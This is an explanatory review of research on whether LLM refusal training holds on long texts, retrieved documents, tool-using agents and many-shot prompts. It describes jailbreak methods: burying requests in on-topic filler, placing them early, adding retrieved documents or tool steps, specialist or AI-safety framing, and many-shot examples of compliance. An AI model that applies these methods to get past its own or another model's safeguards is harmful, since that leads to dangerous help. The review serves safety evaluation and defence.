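# Does Safety Training on Single Inputs Carry Over to Many Images, Long Texts and Sets of Documents?

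## What would it mean for safety training to carry over to larger inputs?

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that have learned from very large collections of text to continue the text they are given. Vision-language models also take images and answer in text. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a fraud or a weapon. Standard safety tests mostly use requests of a sentence or two, sometimes with one picture, but people also give these models whole contracts, folders of emails, scanned books and photo albums. Researchers can measure whether refusal learned on short inputs holds on these larger ones, but the measurement is easy to get wrong.

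### Tokens and context windows

A model takes in text as tokens, which are pieces such as a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens is about 75 English words. Images become tokens too. Gemini models count a picture of at most 384 pixels on each side as 258 tokens, and a larger one as several tiles of 258 tokens each, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. So a small picture takes up about as much room as 150 to 200 words.

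A model's context window is the maximum amount of text and image data, measured in tokens, that it can handle at once, including the answer it is writing. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens and accept up to 600 images or PDF pages per request. The number of words that fit depends on how the model splits text into tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives roughly 555,000 words for recent models and 750,000 for older ones. A harmful request of fifteen words is about twenty tokens, or one fifty-thousandth of a one-million-token window.

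### How models learn to refuse

In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. After this stage, it will continue a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. Developers change this in two main ways, often using both. They can collect good answers to a set of requests, including refusals of the harmful ones, and train the model to make such answers more likely. They can also have the model produce several answers to the same request, have a person or another AI system choose the best one, and train the model to make similar answers more likely.

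Both procedures teach the model a tendency from examples, not a rule that applies to every input, and that tendency may or may not extend to inputs unlike the examples. It is reasonable to expect that it would, because a harmful request has the same words wherever it appears, and a model that can find it in a long document has all the information it needs to refuse. But the examples may have taught something narrower, such as refusing when a short message openly names a harmful act, because most of them had that in common. Both accounts predict near-perfect refusal of short requests, so tests on short requests cannot show which is correct.

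Some companies add a second defence, a safety filter (also called a guardrail or guard model). This is a separate model that labels either the user's prompt or the answer as safe or unsafe. To judge an answer, it reads the prompt as well. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has such filters for cybersecurity and biology. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which offers the model, customers get a refusal notice when the filter blocks their request. A filter and the model behind it can fail independently, so each needs its own test on larger inputs.

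*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) reports that developers train and evaluate filters almost exclusively on short text. Less direct evidence suggests that refusal training for the models themselves also relies mostly on short material. One reason is the cost of raters' time. A rater can judge a one-line request and a one-paragraph answer in about a minute, but judging an answer about 300 pages may mean reading all 300. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a model for business customers, cites the complexity of human annotation as the reason for having another model write its long training examples, though those examples taught general skill with long texts, not refusal specifically. *LongSafety* (2025), a safety test made of long texts, relied on crowd workers to find documents by hand. It reports that safety on short texts does not match safety on long ones.

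The usual safety tests also tend to use short, single inputs. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* that well-known collections such as HarmBench largely check whether models refuse openly stated requests. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) paired each question with one image in *MM-SafetyBench*, an early safety test for vision-language models. A developer whose model does well on such tests has learned little about how it handles forty documents at once.

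### Three ways an input grows

An input can grow when someone adds filler or repeated examples, or splits its content into parts. Each change places different demands on a model, so a model that becomes less safe under one won't necessarily become less safe under the others.

Filler is harmless material around the content that matters. Suppose someone pastes a 400-page cookbook into a chat and, halfway through, inserts a question about how many kilometres make 40 miles. The question is the same as it would be on its own, but it makes up only a tiny part of the input. This fall in share is called dilution. Chen and colleagues measure the share by dividing the number of words in the passage of interest by the number in the whole input. A 50-word passage makes up 20 percent of a 250-word text and 0.16 percent of a 32,000-word one.

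Repeated examples affect the model in another way. Suppose a prompt opens with 200 questions about capital cities, each followed by a rhyming answer, and ends with a question about the capital of Peru. The model will probably answer in rhyme, even without an instruction to do so. Each worked example, or shot, demonstrates how the assistant in this conversation behaves, and models tend to continue the pattern. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this tendency by placing a harmful request after many examples of an assistant complying with such requests.

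Divided content spreads one aim over several places. Suppose a folder holds three emails. In one, someone asks eight colleagues to keep Friday evening free; in another, someone orders a cake with Ana's name on it; in the third, someone asks everyone not to mention any of this to Ana. None of the emails contains the words "surprise party", but a model given the folder and asked to write out the plan will describe one, inferring an aim that no single email states. Each email is a fragment of a divided request. If the fragments together amounted to a plan for a crime, the model would have no explicit request to refuse and would have to judge an aim it had inferred itself.

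Long texts, sets of documents and sets of images can all grow in any of these ways. In a set of images, filler might be 80 holiday photos around one photo of a handwritten question. Examples might be a series of pictures with captions in the same peculiar style, followed by a picture without a caption. Divided content might be photos of six ingredients, with a question about what they make. Real inputs also mix the types. For example, when fragments are scattered through a novel, the rest of the novel is filler. A statement that a model "becomes less safe on long inputs" therefore doesn't identify which kind of growth made it less safe.

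### The transfer gap

The transfer gap puts a number on the loss. Take a set of harmful requests and prepare each one twice, in a short form and in a larger form. Let S(short) be the share of the requests that the model handles safely in the short form, and S(large) the share it handles safely in the larger form. Then

G = S(short) − S(large).

Suppose a model handles 98 of 100 requests safely when each arrives alone, and 60 of the same 100 when each arrives in its larger form. The gap is 98 − 60 = 38 percentage points. For a safety filter, the calculation is the same, but unsafe recall replaces S. Unsafe recall is the share of unsafe inputs that the filter labels unsafe.

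Both figures must come from the same requests. If the 98 came from one collection and the 60 from another, the gap might exist because the second collection contained harder requests rather than because the inputs were larger. Using the same requests also lets researchers find the ones that went from a safe answer to an unsafe one, which are the cases they need to explain first. In the example, there are at least 38 such requests, and as many as 40 if the two that failed alone both got safe answers in the larger form.

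A gap near zero is evidence that safety carried over only if the model was safe on short requests to begin with. A model that handles 30 requests in 100 safely in both forms has no gap, but it handles most requests unsafely. G also cannot exceed S(short), so a model that is weak on short requests may show a smaller gap than a strong one while being more dangerous in both forms. Reports should therefore give both rates alongside the gap.

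Because of chance, a gap of 38 points measured on 100 requests is uncertain by roughly ten points either way. Fu and colleagues estimate such a range by resampling. They draw requests at random from their own set, with repeats allowed, until they have a new set of the same size, and recompute the gap. They do this 10,000 times and take the middle 95 percent of the results as the range. Each time they draw a request, they include all of its forms, which preserves the matching.

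Testing a third form of each request can show what kind of growth causes the gap. Suppose the larger form in the example consists of fragments scattered through a long book. Researchers can also place the whole request, undivided, in the same book. If the model handles 95 of those safely, filler accounts for 3 points of the gap and division for the other 35. Fu and colleagues designed their test of divided requests this way. Chen and colleagues use a similar method to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. They surround a harmful passage with filler in some inputs and fill others of equal length entirely with copies of the passage, so that its share stays at 100 percent at any length. If a filter fails on the filler inputs but succeeds on the copies, it has trouble with dilution. If it fails on both, length itself is at least part of the problem.

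### What can distort the gap

A model that fails to understand the larger input looks safe. It may miss a request buried in 400 pages, or misread the writing in a photograph, and then give an irrelevant reply. That reply is harmless, so S(large) goes up and the gap shrinks, although the model refused nothing. The risk rises with input size. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows. Liu and colleagues found that some vision-language models described a picture when they should have declined the question about it. They therefore report both the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test cases that draw a harmful answer, and the refusal rate, which is the share in which the answer opens with a refusal. A model that scores low on both probably didn't understand the input.

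*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excludes the cases that the model misunderstood. Its conditional attack success rate is the number of harmful answers divided by the number of remaining cases. In the invented example, 40 of the 100 larger inputs drew harmful answers, so the plain attack success rate is 40 percent. If the model misunderstood another 20, the conditional rate is 40 out of 80, or 50 percent. The safe share then falls from 60 to 50 percent, and the gap between short and larger inputs widens from 38 points to about 48. For a proper match, the same 20 requests must also be removed from the short inputs.

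A harmless task with the same structure tests understanding more directly. For each harmful request, researchers write a harmless one on a related subject, cut it into the same number of fragments, scatter them through the same amount of filler and end with the same question. Then they score whether the model worked out the aim. The emails about Ana could be used for this. If the model gets 96 of 100 harmless aims right, it can evidently find and combine fragments at this length. Confusion then probably explains only about four of its 60 safe results, and the gap of 38 points is about right or slightly too small. If the model gets only 45 right, it would also fail to follow about 55 of the harmful inputs, and confusion could explain nearly all of the 60 safe results.

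Fu and colleagues use this check and are careful not to overstate what it shows. Success on harmless material does not show how a model processed any particular harmful request. A model could also score well by listing the fragments in a sensible order without inferring their combined meaning.

Harmless tasks also reveal the reverse problem, over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refused every input above a certain length would score 100 on S(large) and have a slightly negative gap, yet it would be useless for long documents. The results need to report over-refusal next to the gap, or a model that refuses indiscriminately will appear to be recognizing harmful requests.

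The choice of test cases can widen the gap. Suppose researchers write larger forms of 1,000 harmful requests and try them on a model that answers 200 of them harmfully, for a safe share of 80 percent. If they publish only those 200 as a test, the same model will score close to zero on it, and the gap will grow from about 18 points to more than 90. Other models with similar weaknesses will also look worse than they would on the full 1,000.

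Selection can also raise S(short). Liu and colleagues put each candidate question to OpenAI's GPT-4 and discarded those it answered precisely. This was reasonable, since they wanted only questions that a model should refuse. But removing the requests that a model answers when they are short raises S(short) for that model, and probably for similar ones, which leaves more room for the score to fall on larger inputs. Fixing the list before testing any model on it is safer. Fu and colleagues did this with their harmful requests, taking the first 100 from AdvBench, an existing collection.

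Researchers must also decide how to judge which answers are harmful. Wang and colleagues gathered 261,120 answers, far more than people could read, so they had another language model score each one from 1 to 5. Fu and colleagues also use a five-point scale, but they count an answer as unsafe only at 5, when it fulfils the harmful request outright. Their safety ratio is the share of test cases that score below 5. Wang and colleagues count both 4 and 5 as unsafe. In Fu and colleagues' scoring rules, a 4 means that the answer contains forbidden content but does not directly deliver what the user asked for.

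The choice of cut-off can change the gap considerably. Suppose that in the invented example 40 of the larger inputs drew a 5 and another 12 drew a 4, while two of the short requests drew a 5 and one drew a 4. Counting only the fives as failures gives a gap of 98 − 60 = 38 points. Counting the fours as well gives 97 − 48 = 49 points from the same answers. Definitions of harm also differ. For questions about law, money or health, Liu and colleagues count an answer as safe only if the model says that it is not qualified to advise and adds a warning, so a plain and helpful reply counts as a failure.

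Using one judge and one cut-off for both forms removes part of this problem. Fu and colleagues also had three judge models score a sample of the same answers and measured how often the judges agreed, and Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of three engineers. Agreement among judge models is somewhat reassuring, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Fu and colleagues gave the judge only the original one-sentence request and the answer, without the long input. This is worth copying because a long input might make the judge itself less accurate and so distort the measured effect of length.

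Wording often changes along with size. A short request typically asks outright how to do something, while its larger form might ask the model to summarise a procedure from the attached documents. If the model refuses the short request and answers the larger one, the cause could be the documents or the milder phrasing. Phrasing can have a large effect. When Wang and colleagues put the same harmful aims into six framings, including a story and an academic analysis, attack success differed by more than 40 points between the most and least effective, which is more than the entire gap in the invented example.

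The remedy is to keep the wording constant. Fu and colleagues end every input with the same neutral question, even when the input contains the whole harmful request in plain words. Tests with images can likewise add pictures unrelated to the request. Wang and colleagues use blank images, random noise and nature photographs to separate the effect of adding any picture from the effect of what it shows. Filler text needs similar care, because a violent passage would change more than the length. Chen and colleagues take their filler from Wikipedia, run every passage through several safety filters, and discard any that even one filter marks unsafe.

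## Is a plainly stated harmful request still refused among long texts or many documents?

In most published tests, models refuse a plainly stated harmful request less often when other text surrounds it. Such a request should be the easiest kind to refuse in a large input, because the model doesn't have to combine fragments or infer an aim. The refusal rate falls by anywhere from one or two percentage points to about 60, depending on the model, the subject of the surrounding text and where the request appears in it.

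### From instructions alone to long texts

*LongSafety* tests 16 models on 1,543 cases, each with a long text and a short harmful instruction. (Another paper of the same name, by Huang and colleagues, is about training.) The texts average 5,424 words, or about 7,200 tokens, which is less than one percent of a million-token window. Crowd workers found the texts by searching the web for keywords such as "fraud" and "self-harm", and sometimes joined several related documents. They wrote three instructions for each text, and the researchers kept the one that seemed most likely to draw an unsafe answer. The cases cover seven kinds of harm and six tasks: answering questions, writing new text, brainstorming, summarising, rewriting and role-play. For instance, one text compares how suburban and inner-city drug dealers handle conflicts, and its instruction asks for three methods of drug dealing.

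Each model received every instruction three times: alone, before the text and after the text. The table gives the results for six of the 16 models.

| Model | Safe with instruction alone (%) | Safe with long text (%) | Transfer gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 | 12.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 76.8 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9 | 51.6 | 25.3 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 33.3 |
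| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.2 | 31.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 60.8 |

All 16 models were less safe with the long texts than with short instructions alone. A good score on the instructions was little guarantee of a good score with long texts. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, ranked second among the eight open models on instructions alone but seventh with long texts.

The scoring method exaggerates these gaps. A case with a long text counts as safe only if the model answers safely with the instruction in both positions, whereas the instruction alone is tested once. If a model answered safely 88 percent of the time in each position, and its failures in the two positions were unrelated, it would pass both about 77 percent of the time, which is roughly Claude 3.5 Haiku's score. Haiku's gap on single tries could therefore be as small as two points. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 8B would answer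 safely in about 37 percent of single tries, still only half its rate on instructions alone. In practice, a model that answers an instruction unsafely in one position is probably more likely to do so in the other, so the gaps on single tries should lie between these estimates and the published figures.

Some instructions also make little sense without their text. In one, the model is told to rewrite an article so that it claims all wars are just. A model without the article may ask for it, which is a safe answer but not a refusal. About a tenth of the cases are rewriting tasks, so this could add several points to the gap. The definition of harm is also broad enough to include this example, though some people would see nothing wrong with writing a one-sided essay on war.

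The models could recognise most of the instructions as harmful when prompted to. The researchers tried two existing safety prompts, general reminders to behave responsibly or to put safety ahead of helpfulness. With the stronger one, GPT-4o's share of safe responses on long texts rose from 40.4 to 95.2 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 13.4 to 84.4 percent. Because every instruction in the test is harmful, these figures don't show how many harmless requests the models would refuse with the same prompt.

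### Length and relevance

Adding a long text about fraud to a request about fraud makes the input longer and also adds material on the same subject. To separate these two effects, *LongSafety* tested four models on 400 cases, giving each instruction alone, with random words, with a text from a different category of harm, and with its original text. The last three inputs had the same length. All four models were least safe with the original text, while random words and unrelated texts had about the same effect. The gap between the original text and the other two was clear for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but much smaller for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, so most of the Llama models' loss of safety seems to come from adding any long text.

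A second experiment varied the length of the text. The researchers took 200 cases with texts of more than 8,000 words, cut each text into 100-word paragraphs, and had GPT-4o mini score how relevant each paragraph was to the harm. They then built texts of different lengths, using the most relevant paragraphs first. The two Llama models became steadily less safe as the texts grew. The two GPT models became much less safe between no text and 500 words, then barely changed as thousands more words were added. The researchers conclude that relevance probably matters more than length for the GPT models. That fits the first experiment, but going from no text to 500 words also changes the task from answering a question to working with a document.

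Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, tested whether filler text can be used to attack a model. They took 80 harmful requests from HarmBench and surrounded each with harmless passages on the same subject, which a language model had written and which did not contain the answer. They counted non-refusals separately from answers that fulfilled the request. With longer filler, the attack success rate rose from 23.7 to 58.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, from 23.7 to 42.5 percent for Qwen2.5 7B and from 23 to 29 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini's increase is only about five of the 80 requests, so it may be due to chance.

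Mistral 7B behaved differently. It refused less and less as the filler grew, but its attack success rate fell slightly, from 58 to 54.5 percent, probably because the long text also made it worse at the tasks it didn't refuse. Counting only harmful answers would have missed the drop in refusals, which by itself would have suggested a growing danger.

When Shah and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B unrelated web-page code in place of the on-topic passages, the filler had much less effect. This suggests that length itself is not a main cause of the loss, although the paper's introduction says it is. The result is also hard to reconcile with *LongSafety*, where the same model lost most of its safety whatever the text was about. Differences between the two tests might explain the disagreement. *LongSafety* counts a wide range of undesirable answers as unsafe, while Shah and colleagues count only answers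 that fulfil the request. Web-page code may also be easier for a model to ignore than prose. A cleaner test would use one set of requests and vary only the length of unrelated text, as Fu and colleagues do at 16,000 and 64,000 tokens in the control for their work on divided requests.

### The position of the request

Shah and colleagues also varied the position of the request within a harmless text of 20,000 tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, both compliance and harmful success fell steadily as the request moved from the beginning of the text to the end.

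Qwen2.5 7B showed a different pattern, refusing least often but also giving the fewest harmful answers when the request was near the middle. It probably failed to detect the request there and wrote something harmless about the surrounding text. It detected the request at both the beginning and the end, but was more likely to comply at the beginning and refused more often at the end.

The researchers saw the same advantage for early requests in a web-browsing agent based on GPT-4o. An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or an email program. With every attack method they tried, the agent took more harmful actions when the harmful goal was near the top of its instructions than when it was at the bottom. *LongSafety* gives one example each from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B in which the model followed a harmful instruction placed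 before a long text but declined the same instruction placed after it. Its researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that order can matter for these models, but not how often it does.

Shah and colleagues suggest that part of the cause is the training examples, in which a refusal usually comes right after the harmful request. When 20,000 tokens separate the request from the answer, the input no longer looks much like those examples. The researchers recommend that software for long documents put the user's question last. This takes almost no effort, but it helps only if the software can tell the question from the document, and a user can paste a text that already has a request in its first line.

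### When a model refuses more because it understands less

An agent's input grows long as it works, because the record of earlier steps stays in the context window. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested four models as agents on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools and a harmless counterpart for comparison. They used the easiest version of the tasks, which spells out every step and names the first tool to use, so a model is unlikely to fail merely because the task is too hard.

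The researchers placed up to 200,000 tokens of filler before or after the task description. There were four kinds of filler: random tokens, passages from fiction, encyclopedia and textbook passages about the task's subject, and descriptions of other tasks that the agent was supposed to ignore. They recorded how often each agent refused and how much of the task it completed.

When random tokens were added as filler after the task, GPT-4.1-nano refused more often and Grok 4 Fast refused less often. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5 percent of harmful tasks without filler and about 40 percent with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80 percent to about 10 percent according to the paper's abstract, but only by half, to about 40 percent, according to the results section. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with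 up to 50,000 tokens of filler, then more often as the input approached the limit of its context window.

GPT-4.1-nano refused harmful requests much more often in long inputs, but its score on harmless tasks fell from about 80 to 40 percent over the same range. Some of the refusals may therefore have occurred because the model could no longer follow the task. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of them. The refusal rate was lower at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while the model's ability kept declining, which is hard to explain as growing caution. We would also need the refusal rate on harmless tasks of the same length to judge whether the model still recognises harm.

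The falling refusal rate of Grok 4 Fast needs the same care. Its score on harmless tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000, despite an advertised context window of two million tokens. Its score on harmful tasks also dropped severely, so the model agreed to more harmful tasks but could hardly carry them out. This lack of skill is weak protection, because developers are working hard to improve models at long tasks. A later model with the same refusal behaviour and better skills would do real damage.

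A refusal prevents less harm if the agent has already done part of the task, such as looking up a person's home address before declining to write a threatening letter. A small share of refusals came only after the agent had used at least one tool. For Grok 4 Fast, the proportion of refusals that came this late was larger with longer filler.

Relevance and position also seem to have different effects here. GPT-4.1-nano completed harmful tasks somewhat more often with fiction as filler than with on-topic text. It completed them less often with random tokens, and least often with descriptions of other tasks. Performance fell faster when the filler came after the task than when it came before, so an early request led to less completed harm, the reverse of what Shah and colleagues found. The difference probably comes from the amount of work involved. A chat model only has to answer one request,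 while an agent has to follow a list of instructions through many steps and loses track of them when the list is 100,000 tokens back. An early request may therefore weaken both the tendency to refuse and the ability to comply, and the resulting harm depends on the balance between them.

Four models are too few to show which pattern is typical. The researchers also reached three of them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' systems. Any of those companies may run its own safety filter, and the researchers couldn't separate a filter's refusals from the model's. A change that looks like a failure of safety training might therefore be partly due to a filter. Pages of random tokens are also rare in real use, where an agent's context window fills with search results, code and error messages.

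Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested more realistic material in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*. They gave 11 recent vision-language models harmful requests with an image, once with tools and once without. Some requests depend on the image for part of their meaning, such as one asking how to do what a photographed pickpocket is doing. The tools let the model zoom in, read text in the image, label objects and run code. Every model refused less often with tools than without them on all three collections of requests. The average rate of failing to refuse rose from 14.6 to 16.8 percent for GPT-5.4, from 20.8 to 25.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 38.7 to 51.3 percent for GLM-5V-Turbo. The average increase across all 11 models was 5.7 percentage points.

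Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures became more common with each additional tool output. The growing record may not be the cause, because the model controls how many tools it uses, and a model that is already going to refuse does not need to zoom in on anything. In a more informative second experiment, the researchers inserted the original request and image again after the last tool output, right before the model wrote its answer. This reduced the failure rate for every model, by 7.6 percent on average. The effect is consistent with the evidence on position, but the request now appeared twice, so repetition may account for part of it.

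The information the tools return seems to matter little. When Takehi and colleagues secretly replaced the zoom tool with one that returned the original picture, failure rates were nearly the same, at 34.0 and 34.2 percent. Something about working through tool steps made the models less likely to refuse, even when the steps revealed nothing new.

### Sets of retrieved documents

Many companies connect a chatbot to their own files using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For each question, a search program finds the best-matching passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. RAG reduces invented answers, and one might expect it to make a model safer too if the files are harmless.

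An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without retrieved documents. The documents were five English Wikipedia paragraphs, retrieved by keyword search from more than 20 million. They used a safety filter, Llama Guard 2, to judge the answers. Eight of the 11 models gave considerably more unsafe answers with documents. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent, a transfer gap of 8.9 points. It gave unsafe answers in seven of 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained the most robust model, with very low rates throughout.

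Wikipedia contains some dangerous information, so the researchers checked whether the paragraphs themselves supplied the harmful answers. Two judge models labelled each paragraph, and a set of five counted as unsafe if both judges marked at least one paragraph in it as unsafe. Only 5.3 percent of the sets were unsafe. Llama 3 8B answered unsafely 31.5 percent of the time with an unsafe set and 7.9 percent of the time with an entirely safe one, which was still about 26 times its rate without documents. Because safe sets were much more common, they accounted for 82 percent of the model's unsafe answers. GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6 percent without documents to 11.4 percent with safe sets.

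An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two ways in which harmless documents led to harmful replies. Sometimes the model put a document's information to harmful use. For example, given a passage about police using GPS trackers to follow vehicles, it gave advice on using GPS to escape pursuit. In other cases it drew on knowledge from its training, although its instructions told it to use only the documents. It had refused to share this knowledge when it was given no documents.

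The researchers suspect that a request to summarise sources looks unlike the situations in safety training, so the model treats it as ordinary work and concentrates on being helpful. Their comparison can't fully separate the effect of the documents from that of the task, because the prompt with documents told the model to answer the question from them, while the prompt without documents had different instructions. Some of the 8.9 points may come from this difference in wording. The researchers also assumed that a model should never answer any of the questions, but some are about tailored financial advice or the unauthorised practice of law. They acknowledge that answering a legal question may be acceptable when the documents are legal statutes.

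The presence of documents mattered more than their number. A single paragraph noticeably changed the models' behaviour, and additional ones raised the rate of unsafe answers further. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that one retrieved document also considerably weakened safety in agents that search for information. Safety remained weakened even when better searching raised the share of relevant documents found in the first five results from 16.8 to 49.7 percent.

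Gemma 7B seemed to be an exception, answering unsafely 3.4 percent of the time without documents and 2.2 percent with safe ones. An and colleagues also gave the models harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs. Gemma refused 22.2 percent of these, often with a reply that the documents contained nothing relevant, and answered only 42.5 percent correctly. Most of the other models answered about two thirds or more correctly and refused fewer than 5 percent. Gemma's low rate of unsafe answers was largely due to its failure to use the documents, much like some of GPT-4.1-nano's refusals.

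In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose which documents each model saw, rather than leaving the choice to a search as in the experiments above. They tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that include the answer, documents on the same subject without the answer, and random harmless documents. A reply counted as unsafe if at least two of three safety filters flagged it.

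All five models gave unsafe replies most often when the documents contained the answer. They answered between 41 and 91 percent of the harmful questions correctly with those documents, compared with 6 to 26 percent without documents and 0.3 to 3.2 percent with random documents. The models were also safest with random documents according to the filters. This suggests that extra text alone did not cause the loss of safety, since random documents would then have made the models less safe than no documents.

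But the models with random documents weren't necessarily more cautious. Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated refusals because of harm from refusals for lack of information. Refusals for lack of information became more common with on-topic documents, and even more common with random ones. Without documents, Phi-4 declined a question about a method of causing fatal car accidents because the subject was harmful. With documents about gardening, it replied that they didn't mention the subject. Both replies are harmless, but the second suggests that the model might have answered if it had been given the right document. When the documents contained the answers, Phi-4's share of correct replies to harmful questions rose from 10 to 41 percent.

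Documents on the same subject as the request but without the answer had mixed effects. Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral gave about as many unsafe replies as they did without documents, or fewer. Phi-4 gave slightly more, and Qwen2.5 7B gave clearly more. In one case, Qwen refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. With on-topic documents, it replied that they lacked the answer, then gave one from what it had learned in training. With random documents, it replied only that they lacked the answer.

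This looks milder than the result from An and colleagues, who found that safe documents made most models less safe. The questions may explain the difference. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had Claude write theirs from particular Wikipedia passages, so many are about details that a small model is unlikely to have learned. Without the passage, the model can't give a harmful answer even if it doesn't refuse. An and colleagues took their questions from existing collections that include general requests for instructions, which a model can often answer from memory. On-topic documents may weaken refusal in both cases but lead to harmful answers only when the model has harmful information to give.

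### Specialist subjects

A chemist may ask about toxic compounds to store them safely, but others could misuse the same information. Models therefore learn to consider the setting, and a prompt full of chemistry makes a question about a toxic compound look more like professional work. Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Gray Zone*, found that such specialist text makes a model more willing to answer harmful questions in the same field, such as chemistry, but not harmful questions in general. The exception was text about AI safety research, which weakened refusal across all the categories of harm.

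Hung and colleagues combined safety-research text with a conversation of several turns designed to wear down refusal. They succeeded in more than 93 percent of attempts across seven leading models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Because this was a deliberate attack, the result is weak evidence of what happens when an ordinary user uploads a chemistry paper. The researchers also examined the models' internal activity, the numbers a model computes as it reads. The activity for the attack prompts fell between that for clearly harmless and clearly harmful prompts, in a region where refusal became unreliable.

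This selective effect can explain why a text on the same subject as the request often weakens refusals more than an equally long text about something else. The on-topic text gives the model a reason to regard the request as legitimate, which a novel or a page of random words does not. The effect also means that some of the drop in refusals comes from the model's useful ability to take context into account, since a model that ignored context would refuse a chemist as readily as a poisoner.

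In most of these tests, relevance therefore weakens refusals the most. One on-topic paragraph or a few hundred words can cause a large part of the loss, and a document that contains the answer does more harm than any amount of filler. Position comes second, since it made a large difference for several models, but only in long texts. Length alone has the least consistent effect. It steadily weakened the Llama 3.1 models in *LongSafety*, but other models were safest with random documents, and beyond about 100,000 tokens it damaged some models' competence as well as their refusals. No experiment has varied all three factors on the same requests and models, so this order could change. Developers who test a model by padding harmful requests with unrelated text will probably miss much of the problem.

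## Why can many examples of compliance override refusal?

Examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests show a model how to respond to the next one, while filler does not. In 2024, researchers found that a few hundred such examples could make the leading chat models of the time answer requests they otherwise refused. Later studies differ on how regular this effect is and whether training can remove it.

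### Learning from examples in the prompt

A model that starts answering in rhyme after 200 rhyming examples is using in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The examples don't change the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the next conversation starts without the examples.

*Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) found that many examples in a prompt can override biases from pretraining, which a few examples can't do, and can work about as well as further training. Models also learn refusal in training, so many examples of compliance might override it too. Developers can't simply turn off in-context learning, because people rely on it whenever they paste in a few old reports and ask for a new one in the same style.

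### The first measurements

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to study this attack with hundreds of examples. The examples formed an invented conversation within a single prompt. Anthropic's summary for general readers, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking*, gives 256 as the largest number tested. Earlier researchers had tried only a few, since context windows in early 2023 held about 4,000 tokens. By early 2024, some models could take in millions.

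The researchers used three tasks. The first consisted of harmful requests, such as those about deception or discrimination. The second used yes-or-no questions from personality tests, where the harmful answer is the one a psychopath might give. In the third, the questions were harmless but the example answers were insults. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0 in these tasks, while 256 worked consistently. For the harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers was still rising in the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were also enough to get harmful answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

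The examples did not have to be about the same subject as the final request if they were varied enough. When the request involved deception, the attack worked as well with examples from every other category as with examples of deception, but it failed when all the examples involved discrimination. This suggests that the model learns to answer everything from varied examples, but only one kind of question from narrow ones. An attacker therefore doesn't need samples of the information they are looking for.

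Larger models were often easier to attack. Among Claude 2.0 models of different sizes, the larger ones needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful answer. Larger models also learn faster from examples in many ordinary tasks, and this useful ability probably makes them more vulnerable to the attack.

These results come from models that are now several generations old. The attack also required API access, because the ChatGPT and Claude apps didn't let users insert an invented conversation history.

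### A power law

Counting harmful answers is a crude way to follow this process. If a model's chance of complying rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, a test with 100 requests will probably show zero both times. Anil and colleagues therefore measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular harmful answer and took its negative logarithm, called the negative log-likelihood. This is zero when the model is certain to give the answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Averaged over many requests, it followed a simple formula:

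negative log-likelihood = C n^(−a) + K.

Here n is the number of examples. C sets the starting level, so a larger C means a safer model when there are few examples. The exponent a sets how fast the protection weakens as examples accumulate. K is the level the curve approaches with an unlimited number of examples. If K is zero, the curve becomes a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, where C determines the intercept and a determines the slope.

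As an invented example, suppose the harmful answer is the single word "yes", K is zero, C is 8 and a is 0.5. With 64 examples, the negative log-likelihood is 8/√64 = 1, so the probability of "yes" is e^(−1), or about 37 percent. The table shows how this probability changes if training doubles C or halves a.

| Examples | C = 8, a = 0.5 (%) | C = 16, a = 0.5 (%) | C = 8, a = 0.25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
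| 4 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 16 | 13.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 36.8 | 13.5 | 5.9 |
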